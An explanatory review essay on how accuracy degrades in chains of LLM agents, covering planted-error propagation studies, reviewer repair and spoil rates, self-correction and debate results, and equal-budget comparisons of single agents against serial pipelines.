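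There seem to be no published results on this benchmark for models released since. Tests of single edits suggest that newer models still have the underlying problem. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) tested twelve models on 200 programming tasks that required only deleting code. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 79.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol on 74.0%. When they failed, most models had usually left in code they should have removed, but GPT-5.6 Sol had more often deleted too much or changed something else. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of 210 document-editing tasks, found that agents did substantially worse when they had to keep track of more steps and preserve a document's structure.

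Tests of the final result can also miss unnecessary changes. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) examined 530 repairs in which five frontier models passed the tests but changed far more code than necessary. About a third of the repairs altered the program's outputs, its side effects or how it modified data. Instructions to preserve the original code reduced the unnecessary changes. In a relay, the next agent would start from the altered program.

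### A false figure becomes a conclusion

In the third type of damage, an agent does its job properly but starts from a false figure. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted false figures in a chain of four agents that answered questions about companies' financial filings. A researcher extracted figures, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned the analysis into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checked the report for consistency. Only the researcher saw the filings. After the researcher's turn, a program changed two or three figures per question, for a total of 346 errors across 140 questions. It changed most amounts of money by 15% to 40%.

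Singh and Pawar illustrate the process with Boeing's cost of goods sold, which was $63.1 billion. The researcher gives it as $71.2 billion, and the analyst uses that figure to calculate a rise of 8.3% on the year before. The writer then attributes the rise to supply-chain disruption, and the reviewer approves the report as sound. The analyst's calculation implies costs of about $65.7 billion in the previous year, so with the true figure, costs would have fallen by about 4% rather than risen.

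A checker who has the filing can catch the original error by comparing two numbers. The 8.3% growth rate is harder to check because it may not appear in the filing, so the checker has to work out which two figures it came from, find them and redo the calculation. The explanation is harder still, because supply-chain disruption may have been real even though costs did not rise. A checker without the filing may notice nothing wrong, because the false cost, the growth rate and the explanation all agree with each other.

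Singh and Pawar tested this by asking gpt-4o to look for suspicious claims without giving it any source documents. It flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the researcher's text, 60.4% in the analyst's, 53.2% in the writer's and 50.9% in the reviewer's. The rate fell most at the analyst stage, where the agent calculated new figures, and least at the reviewer stage, where the agent mostly left the text unchanged. This supports Zeng's view that transforming content does more harm than passing it on.

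Some of the decline may be less worrying, however, because the percentages cover all 346 errors at every stage, including any that had already dropped out of the text and so could not be flagged. In another run of the pipeline, without any checks, the false figure was still present in 92.2% of cases after the analyst but only 65.9% after the writer. A short report has no room for every number, so some false figures are left out along with true ones. The 23.7% of errors that the study says "survive completely undetected" in the final report therefore probably include some that were no longer in it.

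### The chance of escaping a check

Singh and Pawar also placed an automatic check after each of the first three agents to compare figures with reference values and pass corrections to the next agent. They report that the checks missed 24.6% of errors after the researcher, 48.3% after the analyst and 89.3% after the writer.

The last two figures are easy to misread. Judging by the widths of the confidence intervals, the researchers divided by all 346 errors each time, although many were no longer in the text by the later checks. Dividing by the number of errors still present gives a rough correction, assuming that every error a check caught was still in the text.

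| Check after | Errors still present | Errors caught | Reported escape rate | Escape rate among errors present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 24.6% | 22% |
| Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 48.3% | 26% |
| Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 89.3% | 57% |

Later checks still miss errors more often, but the increase is much smaller, and most of it comes after the writer. Even this increase may overstate the effect of rewriting, because the errors left for the last check are mainly ones the earlier checks failed to remove.

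The three checks together caught 76.9% of errors, so 23.1% escaped all of them. That is more than twice the 10.6% that Singh and Pawar predict by multiplying the three reported rates, a calculation that assumes the checks fail independently. The two later checks caught almost nothing that the first had missed.

The paper's main practical result is that checking after every stage left 16.2% of errors in the final report, while a single check at the end left 58.4% and no check left 60.7%. But the final check could hardly have lowered the share of surviving errors, because it only detected them and no later agent corrected them. The comparison therefore shows that correcting errors works better than not correcting them, but gives little evidence about when to check. A fairer comparison would send the flagged report back to the writer with the right figures.

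Singh and Pawar describe the original claim as "structurally destroyed" once it has become a calculation or a narrative. That is true for an agent that has only the report. A capable checker that also had the filing could redo the calculation, but their number-matching program was not built to do that. The early check was useful partly because a simple program is good at comparing raw figures.

### From damaged text to wrong answers

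None of these experiments measured how often a chain's final answer was right. Singh and Pawar started from questions with known answers, but they tracked the planted figures instead of grading the answers. Their test also can't show how often a chain produces false figures of its own.

How much damage lowers accuracy depends on how much of the document a question needs and how the damage is spread. Suppose documents keep 81% of their items on average, about Gemini's score after 20 edits, and a question needs three of those items. If each item is lost independently, all three survive in 0.81³, or 53%, of cases. If 81% of documents are intact and the rest are ruined, the question is answerable 81% of the time. Laban and colleagues' chains had sudden large drops, so the real figure is somewhere between these two, and the average score alone isn't enough to predict accuracy.

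The type of damage also affects whether anyone notices it. An agent that receives the vague version of the UEFA story can say it doesn't know the reason for the sanctions. If it receives the version that blames the anthems, it would give a wrong reason and have no cause to doubt it. The Boeing report is worse, because a reader who asks for evidence gets a calculation and an explanation that both support the false conclusion.

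Researchers could measure the loss of accuracy directly by questioning a model after each stage, as Zeng did with the briefs, but asking about conclusions, such as whether costs rose, as well as single figures.

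## Reviewers who can still see the question

The reviewer in Singh and Pawar's pipeline did not receive the financial filings, so it had nothing to check a false figure against. Builders can avoid this by giving every agent the original question and the previous answer. Such a chain loses no evidence, so the minimum risk stays the same and any change in accuracy is a change in excess risk. Accuracy can still fall because a reviewer may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

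This happened in a chain from *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication* (2026), where each agent received a question, a passage that contained the answer and the previous agent's reply. One question was which Italian sculptor was associated with the creation of Baroque sculpture. The first two agents answered Bernini. The third changed the answer to Canova, whose name also appears in the passage, and an automatic checker approved the change.

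### Repairs and spoiled answers

Let a be the share of answers that are right before a review. The reviewer overturns right answers at rate f and repairs wrong ones at rate g. The right answers after the review are those it left alone plus those it repaired, so the new accuracy is

a′ = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)g.

Accuracy stops changing when the reviewer spoils as many answers as it repairs, which means that af = (1 − a)g. Solving for a gives the long-run accuracy

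a* = g/(f + g).

Subtracting a* from both sides of the first equation shows that each review multiplies the distance from a* by 1 − f − g. If the rates stay the same, accuracy after n reviews is

aₙ = a* + (a₀ − a*)(1 − f − g)ⁿ.

Suppose 90% of the first answers are right, and a reviewer overturns 5% of right answers and repairs 30% of wrong ones. After one review, accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 88.5%. It falls to 87.5% after a second review and approaches 0.30/0.35, or about 85.7%, with more reviews. Accuracy falls at first review because there are nine times as many right answers as wrong ones, while the reviewer is only six times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to overturn a right one. If only 60% of the first answers were right, the same reviewer would raise accuracy to 69% after one review and 82.7% after five.

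A review therefore helps when a is below g/(f + g), or equivalently when g/f exceeds a/(1 − a). The ratio g/f must be above 1.5 for a model that is right 60% of the time, above 9 at 90% and above 99 at 99%. A reviewer that repairs 30% of errors would make a 99% accurate model less accurate even if it spoiled only one right answer in 200.

The four-option formula for message-only chains is a special case. An agent that keeps the current letter with probability γ and otherwise picks one of the four at random has f = 3(1 − γ)/4 and g = (1 − γ)/4, so its long-run accuracy is 25%. An agent that can see the question can do much better because it doesn't have to guess when it corrects an answer.

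Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same equations for a model that reviews its own answers. They estimated both rates from a single review and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured curves for a range of models and benchmarks. They call g/(f + g) an upper bound, which is correct only for a chain whose accuracy starts below it.

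Constant rates are an assumption, though, and there is good reason to expect g to fall with each review. If half of a model's errors are slips, which a review repairs 60% of the time, and half are misunderstandings, which it never repairs, the first review repairs 30% of the errors. The second repairs only about 17% of the remaining errors, because most of them are misunderstandings.

### The 2023 self-correction experiments

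The best-known test of such a chain is in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), published at ICLR 2024. A model answered a question, then reviewed its answer and answered again using the review, for up to two rounds and without outside feedback. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge. GPT-3.5 answered the full sets of 1,319 and 1,221 questions, and the other models answered 200 from each. The table shows accuracy for the first answer and after each round.

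| Model | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% → 75.1% → 74.7% | 75.8% → 38.1% → 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% → 91.5% → 89.0% | 82.0% → 79.5% → 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% → 88.0% → 90.0% | 84.0% → 81.5% → 83.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0% → 43.5% → 36.5% | 64.0% → 37.5% → 36.5% |

Every model ended below its starting accuracy on both benchmarks. For GPT-4-Turbo, the final gaps were only three and two questions out of 200. GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA is far too large to be chance. Its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% in the first round, so it must have changed almost half of its right answers to wrong ones, and more than that if it corrected any wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this benchmark often look relevant, so a prompt that casts doubt on the first choice pushes the model towards another.

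The prompt for GPT-3.5, "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", did cast doubt on the answer by implying that it had problems. A model that follows this instruction will report some even when the answer is correct, so the experiment partly measured how far GPT-3.5 follows a misleading instruction.

Huang and colleagues tried more neutral prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. When they asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why, it scored 91.0% on GSM8K after both rounds, one fewer correct answer than on its first attempt. It also finished with one fewer correct answer on CommonSenseQA. Llama-2 still lost more than 20 points on each benchmark over two rounds. The wording therefore explains some of the lost accuracy, but a weak model can do badly even with a neutral prompt.

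Randomness probably doesn't explain the losses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ran at a temperature of 1, so a second attempt could differ from the first by chance. But a fresh attempt at the same question has the same expected accuracy as the first, so chance alone would not lower accuracy on average.

Earlier studies reported large gains from self-correction on these benchmarks. Huang and colleagues found that those studies had used the answer key to stop the process once an answer was right, which sets f to zero. With the same help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Being told that an answer is wrong also gives the model new outside information. An agent that crossed out each rejected option and guessed among the rest would fix half of its errors in two rounds, which would have brought GPT-3.5 to about 88%.

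Huang and colleagues also criticised other researchers' prompts. In one study of a writing task, the researchers did not make clear in the first prompt that the text had to include every concept on a list, but in the review prompt they asked which ones were missing. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, first drafts covered 81.8% of the concepts and revised drafts only 75.1%.

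### Measured rates for newer models

Two studies let us calculate both rates for newer models, including reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 models with downloadable weights. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including recent ones from Google and Anthropic. In both studies, each model reviewed its own answers without outside feedback. The long-run figures below assume that the rates from a single review would stay the same in later reviews.

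| Study | Model and task | f | g | Before | After | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 2.5% | 27.3% | 92.5% | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| Zhang | Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 3.4% | 26.5% | 64.2% | 71.5% | 88.6% |
| Zhang | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 4.2% | 48.1% | 79.5% | 86.1% | 92.0% |
| Stav and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 3.5% | 25.0% | 84.0% | 85.1% | 87.8% |
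| Stav and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 27.3% | 16.0% | 34.2% | 35.4% | 37.0% |
| Stav and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 37.9% | 19.6% | 35.0% | 34.5% | 34.1% |
| Stav and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 0% | 73.7% | 75.6% | 93.6% | 100% |

The two results for Phi-4-reasoning-plus show why self-correction can't be judged good or bad in general. The model's rate of fixing wrong answers was almost the same on both tasks, and so was its rate of spoiling right ones. Self-correction raised its accuracy by 7.3 points on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference, where more than a third of its first answers were wrong. On GSM8K, where 92.5% of its first answers were right, it fixed 27 answers and spoiled 31.

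Gemini 3 Pro rarely overturned a right answer on BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and gained about one point. But Gemini 2.5 Pro abandoned more than a quarter of its right answers on the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, so reasoning models don't always have a low f. It probably had little confidence in many of the answers it abandoned.

In the SAT (Boolean satisfiability) task, a model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Finding them can be hard, but anyone can check a proposed solution by going through the conditions one by one. This makes the task the best case for a reviewer with no new evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected almost three quarters of its wrong answers on it without making any right ones wrong.

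Checking is harder in materials science, according to *MatSciBench* (2025), because it takes nearly the same knowledge and care as solving the problem. When five models without extended reasoning reviewed their own answers, they made 342 correct answers wrong and 233 wrong answers correct. In about 70% of the cases where a correct answer became wrong, the main cause was that the model saw a nonexistent error in its answer. Review lowered accuracy by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, as one would expect if the models began with more correct answers on the easy questions.

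Better models may also make errors that are harder to repair. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of a stronger DeepSeek model's. DeepSeek's other errors included mistakes in setting up the problem. GPT-3.5's correction rate reached 68% by the third round, while DeepSeek's levelled off at 20% after the first. If this pattern is general, g falls as a rises, and a strong model would need an extremely low f to benefit from review.

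Prompts still matter for newer models. Zhang had 11 models review the same first answers to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, under five instructions. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral wording lowered it least, and wordings that pressed the model to switch answers caused more errors than they corrected.

Some of the measured repairs may only fix the answer's format. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, point out that a scoring program marks an answer wrong if it can't find the answer in the text. A review gives the model a second chance to state its answer clearly, which looks like a correction. They separated this effect from real changes of answer in five tests on two very large models. The apparent gain was as high as 27.5 points, but the net effect was exactly zero among answers the program could find both times.

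One of Zhang's results probably has this problem. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K after a review, the largest gain among the results for which Zhang gives detailed transition counts. But Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured 73.9% for the same model without any review, on 300 questions from that benchmark, in *Debate or Vote*. Zhang's first answers must have scored so low largely because of the prompt, the length limit or the way the program read them. The figures for Phi-4-reasoning-plus on GSM8K also need care, since about half of its first reasoning texts hit a length limit before finishing.

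The rate f can be too high for similar reasons. In one multi-agent run on GSM8K in *Do More Agents Help?* (2026), 36 of 350 right first answers ended up wrong, while 6 of 21 wrong ones ended up right. On one problem, which asked how many pieces of fruit were left, the first agent correctly answered 12, and so did the later agents, including the last. No reviewer had overturned the right answer, but the system recorded 10 as its final answer.

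These studies suggest that some newer models change only 2% to 4% of their right answers to wrong ones on tasks they do well, a far smaller share than GPT-3.5 changed on CommonSenseQA. There seem to be no published rates for the strongest models of late 2026.

### When another model wrote the answer

Builders often hope that a different model will catch mistakes the first one missed. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, tested this with 48 pairs of models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models in each pair reviewed each other's answers, for a total of 96 combinations. The reviewer saw the question, the full answer, and a note that the answer might be right or wrong.

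Review usually looks good compared with the first model's answer, but only 9 of the 96 combinations did better than the stronger model alone. When Qwen3-8B reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's answers in mathematics, accuracy rose by 33.2 points, but it would have been another 6.4 points higher if Qwen3-8B had answered the questions itself.

Accuracy fell because reviewers followed the answer they were shown. One question asked how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. These numbers are the squares of the primes up to 31, so there are 11. Llama listed the primes only up to 29 and answered 10. Qwen answered 11 when it worked alone. As a reviewer, it correctly worked out that the primes could go up to 31.62, but then listed them only up to 29 and approved the answer 10.

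When the first model was wrong and the reviewer had been right alone, the final answer was right only 40% of the time with the stronger model as reviewer, and 17% with the weaker one. Models that reviewed their own answers kept over 90% of the right ones, so a second pass alone doesn't explain the losses. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) supports this with a control in which agents went through the same review steps but saw a placeholder instead of another agent's message. Agents that saw a wrong message lost more right answers than those that saw the placeholder. Zhang and Shrestha ran their main tests with Qwen3's thinking mode off, so reasoning models may follow a wrong answer less often.

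A simple calculation shows what a reviewer must do to add anything. Suppose it keeps the existing answer with probability k, whether or not that answer is right, and otherwise gives the answer it would have given alone. If its own accuracy is b, the result is

a′ = ka + (1 − k)b.

The resulting accuracy lies between those of the two models, so the reviewer can't beat the better model this way. To beat it, the reviewer must keep right answers more often than wrong ones. If the reviewer is a copy of the first model, the accuracies a and b are equal and the review changes nothing on average.

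A model's own accuracy is therefore a weak predictor of how well it reviews. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 MMLU questions, of which the first model, Haiku 5.5, answered 786 correctly. The two reviewers, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, each scored 803 on their own. Haiku 4.5 corrected 98 of the first model's wrong answers but spoiled 122 right ones, which left 762 correct. GPT-5.4-mini corrected 93 and spoiled only 66, which left 813. They corrected similar shares of the wrong answers (46% and 43%), but Haiku 4.5 spoiled 15.5% of the right answers and GPT-5.4-mini 8.4%. Bui and Mai open their paper with this case, so the contrast may be sharper than usual.

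### Debate and expected correctness

In a debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. Like reviewers, they can still see the question, and they may change a right answer as well as a wrong one. Choi and colleagues prove that, in their model of this process, debate does not change expected correctness.

They represent an agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The agent picks an answer at random, with probabilities that depend on the weights. It then reads the group's answers, including its own, and adds one unit of weight to an answer for every agent that chose it. Suppose five identical agents each have a weight of 6 on the right answer and a total of 4 on the others, so their belief in the right answer is 0.6. On average, three of the five choose it, and the new belief is (6 + 3)/(10 + 5), which is still 0.6.

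The same holds for any numbers. If the total weight is A, the belief is p and the agent reads N answers, the expected new belief is

(pA + Np)/(A + N) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. The belief can still rise or fall in a single debate. In the example, it rises to 11/15, or 73%, if all five agents are right and falls to 40% if all are wrong.

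The result assumes, among other things, that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. This holds if identical agents all read one another, or if an agent reads only its own previous answer, as in self-review. Choi and colleagues show that it can fail when three agents are arranged in a line and each reads only its neighbours. They also assume that all agents answer at the same time, and leave debates in which agents answer in turn for future work. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover a chain of different reviewers.

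The most doubtful assumption is that agents only count answers. An agent in the model never notices that one argument is better than another or goes back to the question to check. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a term for an agent's private critique of what it has read. If that critique favours the right answer, expected correctness rises. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that state their confidence, provided it tends to be higher when they are right. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival theory in which one strongly correct response is enough to improve the next round.

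Choi and colleagues' measurements only partly fit the theorem. Over five rounds with Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy per agent stayed at about 80% on professional medicine and 79% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference. But it fell from 77.4% to 72.9% on GSM8K and from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. Debate seems to have made these agents worse on the tasks that needed the most reasoning. Another model may do better. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B gained little from debate over a simple vote, while Qwen3-4B gained in every round.

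The theorem is also hard to reconcile with constant review rates. If f and g are constant, accuracy moves towards the same limit wherever it starts, whereas if accuracy is a martingale, its expected value stays where it started. Both models are meant to cover self-review. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues set the accuracy of the first answers to different levels, repeated review led to the same final accuracy, which favours constant rates. But the mistakes in an artificial mix of right and wrong answers may be easier to correct than a model's own.

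Choi and colleagues also ran a version in which an agent that had given a right answer could no longer change it. After five rounds, the group's accuracy on formal logic was 68.3%, compared with 50.0% in an ordinary debate. Like the earlier self-correction studies, this version needs the answer key, but it shows how much accuracy these agents lost by abandoning right answers.

### Inherited views and shared errors

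*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) measures how much weight agents give to a view they inherit. It tested chains of three agents that judged cases on a seven-point scale. Every agent had the background evidence, and each one after the first also received the previous agent's verdict and reasons. When the inherited verdict conflicted with what the agent's model had concluded from the evidence alone, the agent moved off that verdict 42% of the time. On average, it moved about a quarter of the way back to its own conclusion. The cases have no correct answers, so the study measures influence, not accuracy.

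Agents repeated the earlier view in 76% of handoffs between copies of the same model, and in 53% of handoffs between different models. Deference may not explain the whole gap, because two copies of a model given the same evidence tend to reach the same conclusion independently.

The same tendency limits how much can be learned from a copy's approval of an answer. Suppose a model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions. If it always gets the same 10% wrong, a second copy will agree with it every time, even if it answers independently, and their shared answer is still only 90% likely to be right. If each copy instead has a separate 90% chance of being right on every question, the two agree in 82% of cases and are right in almost 99% of those. The second copy is equally accurate in both cases, but its agreement is informative only if the copies don't share the same errors.

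Different models share fewer errors, but a reviewer that has read the first answer loses much of that advantage. In Zhang and Shrestha's pairs, the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on an average of 7.5% of questions. Averaged over all pairs, accuracy was 4.2 points higher when both models answered separately and a simple selector chose between their answers than when the stronger model reviewed the weaker one's answer, which is the better-matched comparison. The advantage was 2.7 points when the weaker model reviewed the stronger one's answer instead.

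## Serial pipelines and single agents with equal thinking budgets

A reviewer can correct an answer without new information if the first agent made poor use of the question. The best argument for adding stages without new evidence is similar: further processing may reduce a real model's excess risk, which is its loss beyond that of an ideal reader of the same text. But a single agent can also do further processing, so a fair test has to give both systems the same amount.

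### Usable information

Mutual information assumes an ideal reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a similar measure for a limited one. They start from a predictive family, which is the set of prediction rules that a reader is able to use. Each rule turns a text X into a probability for every possible answer. For a family F, the uncertainty that remains after reading X is the lowest average log loss that any rule in the family achieves:

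H_F(Y | X) = min 𝔼[−log₂ f(Y | X)], over all rules f in F.

H_F(Y) is the same quantity for a reader who receives no text. The usable information is the difference:

I_F(X → Y) = H_F(Y) − H_F(Y | X).

If F contains every possible rule, usable information equals the mutual information. Xu and colleagues also require that the reader can always ignore the text and give a fixed forecast, so usable information is never negative on average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that it can be negative in a single case, when the model would have done better without the input.

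Encryption is the standard example. Anyone with unlimited computation could recover a text from its encrypted form, so the two versions have the same mutual information with anything one might want to predict. But the encrypted version has almost no usable information for a person or a language model until someone decrypts it.

A simple cipher illustrates this with numbers. Each exam question has four options, and each letter is right equally often. An agent's note gives the right letter in scrambled form, with a randomly chosen key from 0 to 3. For example, "D, key 2" means go back two letters from D, to B. If the next agent can use either the letter or the key but cannot combine them, the note doesn't help it, because each scrambled letter and each key occurs equally often whatever the answer is.

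| Note | Mutual information | Usable information for this reader |
|---|---|---|
| "D, key 2" | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| "B" | 2 bits | 2 bits |

An intermediate stage that decodes the note raises the usable information from 0 to 2 bits without changing the mutual information. The minimum risk is zero both before and after decoding, and decoding removes 2 bits of excess risk.

Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains more carefully that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. The inequality still holds for mutual information, but it has no equivalent for usable information. How much a reader can use also depends on the form of the text or data. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a neural network's internal representation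 can contain a lot of information about an answer in a form too complicated for a given model to use much of it.

An agent in a relay chain might make the next agent's task easier by working out intermediate quantities or restating a contract in plain language. This doesn't show that two agents are better than one, because the agent that did this work could have gone on to answer the question itself. Suppose a predictive family contains everything a model can do in one call with 1,000 reasoning tokens. Two such calls in a row can go beyond that family, but one call with 2,000 tokens may do so too. Splitting the work is better than giving one agent the same total budget only if something limits a single long call, such as a cap on its length or earlier text that distracts the model.

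### Equal budgets on multi-hop questions

Tran and Kiela compared single agents with pipelines on multi-hop questions, which require several facts in sequence. For example, finding the birthplace of a film's director requires first identifying the director. They tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the FRAMES benchmark and the four-hop questions from the MuSiQue benchmark. The prompts included no documents, so the models had to rely on knowledge from training.

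Both systems had the same budget of thinking tokens, which are the tokens used for intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. The single agent could use the whole budget in one call. The serial pipeline had a planner, workers and an aggregator. The workers shared the budget equally, so with 1,000 tokens and four steps, each worker had 250. The aggregator had instructions not to solve the question itself.

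Every worker saw the original question, the plan and the earlier outputs, and the aggregator also saw the question. Tran and Kiela motivate their experiment with the data-processing inequality, but that argument applies only to agents that see messages without the question. Their results measure excess risk, as do results for reviewers who can see the question. The table shows average accuracy over the eight combinations of model and benchmark.

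| Thinking budget (tokens) | Single agent | Serial pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% |

The pipeline's lead at 100 tokens comes mostly from the Gemini models, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro the two systems did not use equal amounts of thinking. On FRAMES, both requested 100 thinking tokens, but Google's interface reported an average of 84 for the single agent and 281 for the pipeline. The pipeline scored 65.4% and the single agent 36.8%. With the Qwen and DeepSeek models, both systems used about 100 tokens, and the pipeline led by only 2.1 points on average. Part of that lead may come from the plan and the workers' outputs, which don't count as thinking but can still contain useful intermediate results. Tran and Kiela consider 100 tokens too few for useful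 reasoning in either system.

With thinking budgets of 1,000 tokens or more, the single agent led by three to four points on average, but the gap varied widely. With 10,000 tokens, DeepSeek scored 41.7% alone and 32.7% in the pipeline on MuSiQue, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69.2% alone and 69.1% in the pipeline on FRAMES.

The rows for large budgets add less evidence than they seem to, because the models rarely used their full allowance. With 10,000 tokens available on MuSiQue, DeepSeek used an average of 724 as a single agent and 1,124 in the pipeline, which did worse despite the extra thinking.

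Other multi-agent designs came closer to the single agent. At 10,000 tokens, debate and an ensemble in which a judge chose among independent answers both averaged 42.0%. The serial pipeline had the lowest average of the five multi-agent designs. But the gap between the pipeline and the single agent may be closing in newer models. In a separate test on MuSiQue without a cap on thinking, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.1% alone and 48.9% in the pipeline.

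### Where the pipeline gained and lost

With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a budget of 1,000 tokens, both systems answered 265 of the 1,175 MuSiQue questions correctly and both failed on 714. Only the single agent was right on 124, and only the pipeline was right on 72. The pipeline therefore helped on some questions, but it answered 52 fewer correctly overall.

Tran and Kiela attribute both effects to how widely the systems searched. The pipeline's reasoning mentioned about twice as many people, places and other entities. The wider search helped when the single agent had settled on a wrong answer too early, but it also led the pipeline away from the conditions in the question. On questions that only the single agent got right, the correct answer appeared in the single agent's reasoning 42.7% of the time and in the pipeline's 18.6% of the time.

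In 23 of those 124 cases, the pipeline had found the right answer in its reasoning but left it out of the final response. Some of these answers were probably lost at a handoff, because later agents received a worker's output but not its reasoning. The single agent made the same mistake in 9 of the 72 cases it lost. The difference of 14 questions explains about a quarter of the single agent's overall lead, so most of the gap came from the reasoning.

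### Unequal computation

A pipeline can score higher than a single agent simply because it has a larger thinking budget. On MuSiQue, Qwen scored 22.9% in the pipeline with 1,000 thinking tokens, 2.9 points above the 20.0% it scored as a single agent with 100. When the single agent also had 1,000 tokens, it scored 26.0%, 3.1 points above the pipeline.

Equal thinking budgets don't guarantee equal computation. Google describes Gemini's budget as a guide, and the model can use more or less than the requested amount. Tran and Kiela compared the reported number of thinking tokens with the length of the visible reasoning. When Gemini 2.5 Flash worked alone on MuSiQue with a budget of 10,000 tokens, the interface reported 1,687 thinking tokens, but the visible reasoning was only about 359 tokens long. With a budget of 1,000, the visible reasoning was about 354 tokens long.

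The pipeline also produced more visible reasoning from the same requested budget, because it made several calls. On MuSiQue with a budget of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about 693 tokens of visible reasoning as a pipeline and about 390 as a single agent. Gemini may also do hidden reasoning, so neither count reliably measures its computation. Tran and Kiela therefore matched the requested budgets, so the Gemini comparisons are less certain than those with Qwen and DeepSeek.

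To get more reasoning from the single agent, they also tried a prompt that asked it to identify ambiguities, form at least two interpretations and choose between them before answering. At 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 33.1% to 35.4% but lowered Qwen from 26.0% to 23.1%. More reasoning can make information usable, but this extra analysis didn't do so for every model.

### Damaged reasoning

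Tran and Kiela predict that pipelines will catch up with a single agent when the agent uses its context badly, because a clean message can be more useful to a model than a context it reads poorly. They tested this on MuSiQue with Qwen and a budget of 1,000 tokens, damaging the context in four ways, at three levels each. The table shows results for the mildest and heaviest levels of the first three kinds of damage, and for the heaviest level of the last.

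| Damage | Single agent | Serial pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| 30% deleted | 24.5% | 22.1% |
| 70% deleted | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| 30% masked | 23.4% | 22.1% |
| 70% masked | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 30% replaced with random tokens | 24.3% | 21.7% |
| 70% replaced with random tokens | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6% | 23.3% |

The single agent was more accurate than the pipeline when the text was lightly damaged, but less accurate when 70% of the text was masked or replaced. The order reversed because the single agent's accuracy fell while the pipeline's hardly changed.

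The reported confidence intervals are often one or two points wide, which seems too narrow for a test of this size. If this test used all 1,175 questions and the two systems disagreed as often as in the main experiment, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.1 points. The pipeline's 2.5-point lead under heavy replacement would be fairly good evidence if it were the only comparison, but it is the most favourable to the pipeline of twelve. The pipeline's 1.1-point lead under heavy masking could easily be due to chance.

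The paper's main text describes the damage as affecting the context, but the procedure in its appendix damages only the reasoning the model has just written. A program corrupts that reasoning, and the model then answers from the corrupted reasoning and the intact question. In the pipeline, each worker writes its output after the damage, so the next worker receives clean text and reasons afresh. This gives the pipeline several chances to recover.

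Heavy replacement also brought both systems close to their accuracy with a thinking budget of only 100 tokens, which was 20.0% for the single agent and 22.0% for the pipeline. The plan and the workers' written outputs may still help a little when reasoning is useless, which would explain both the reversal and the pipeline's small lead at 100 tokens.

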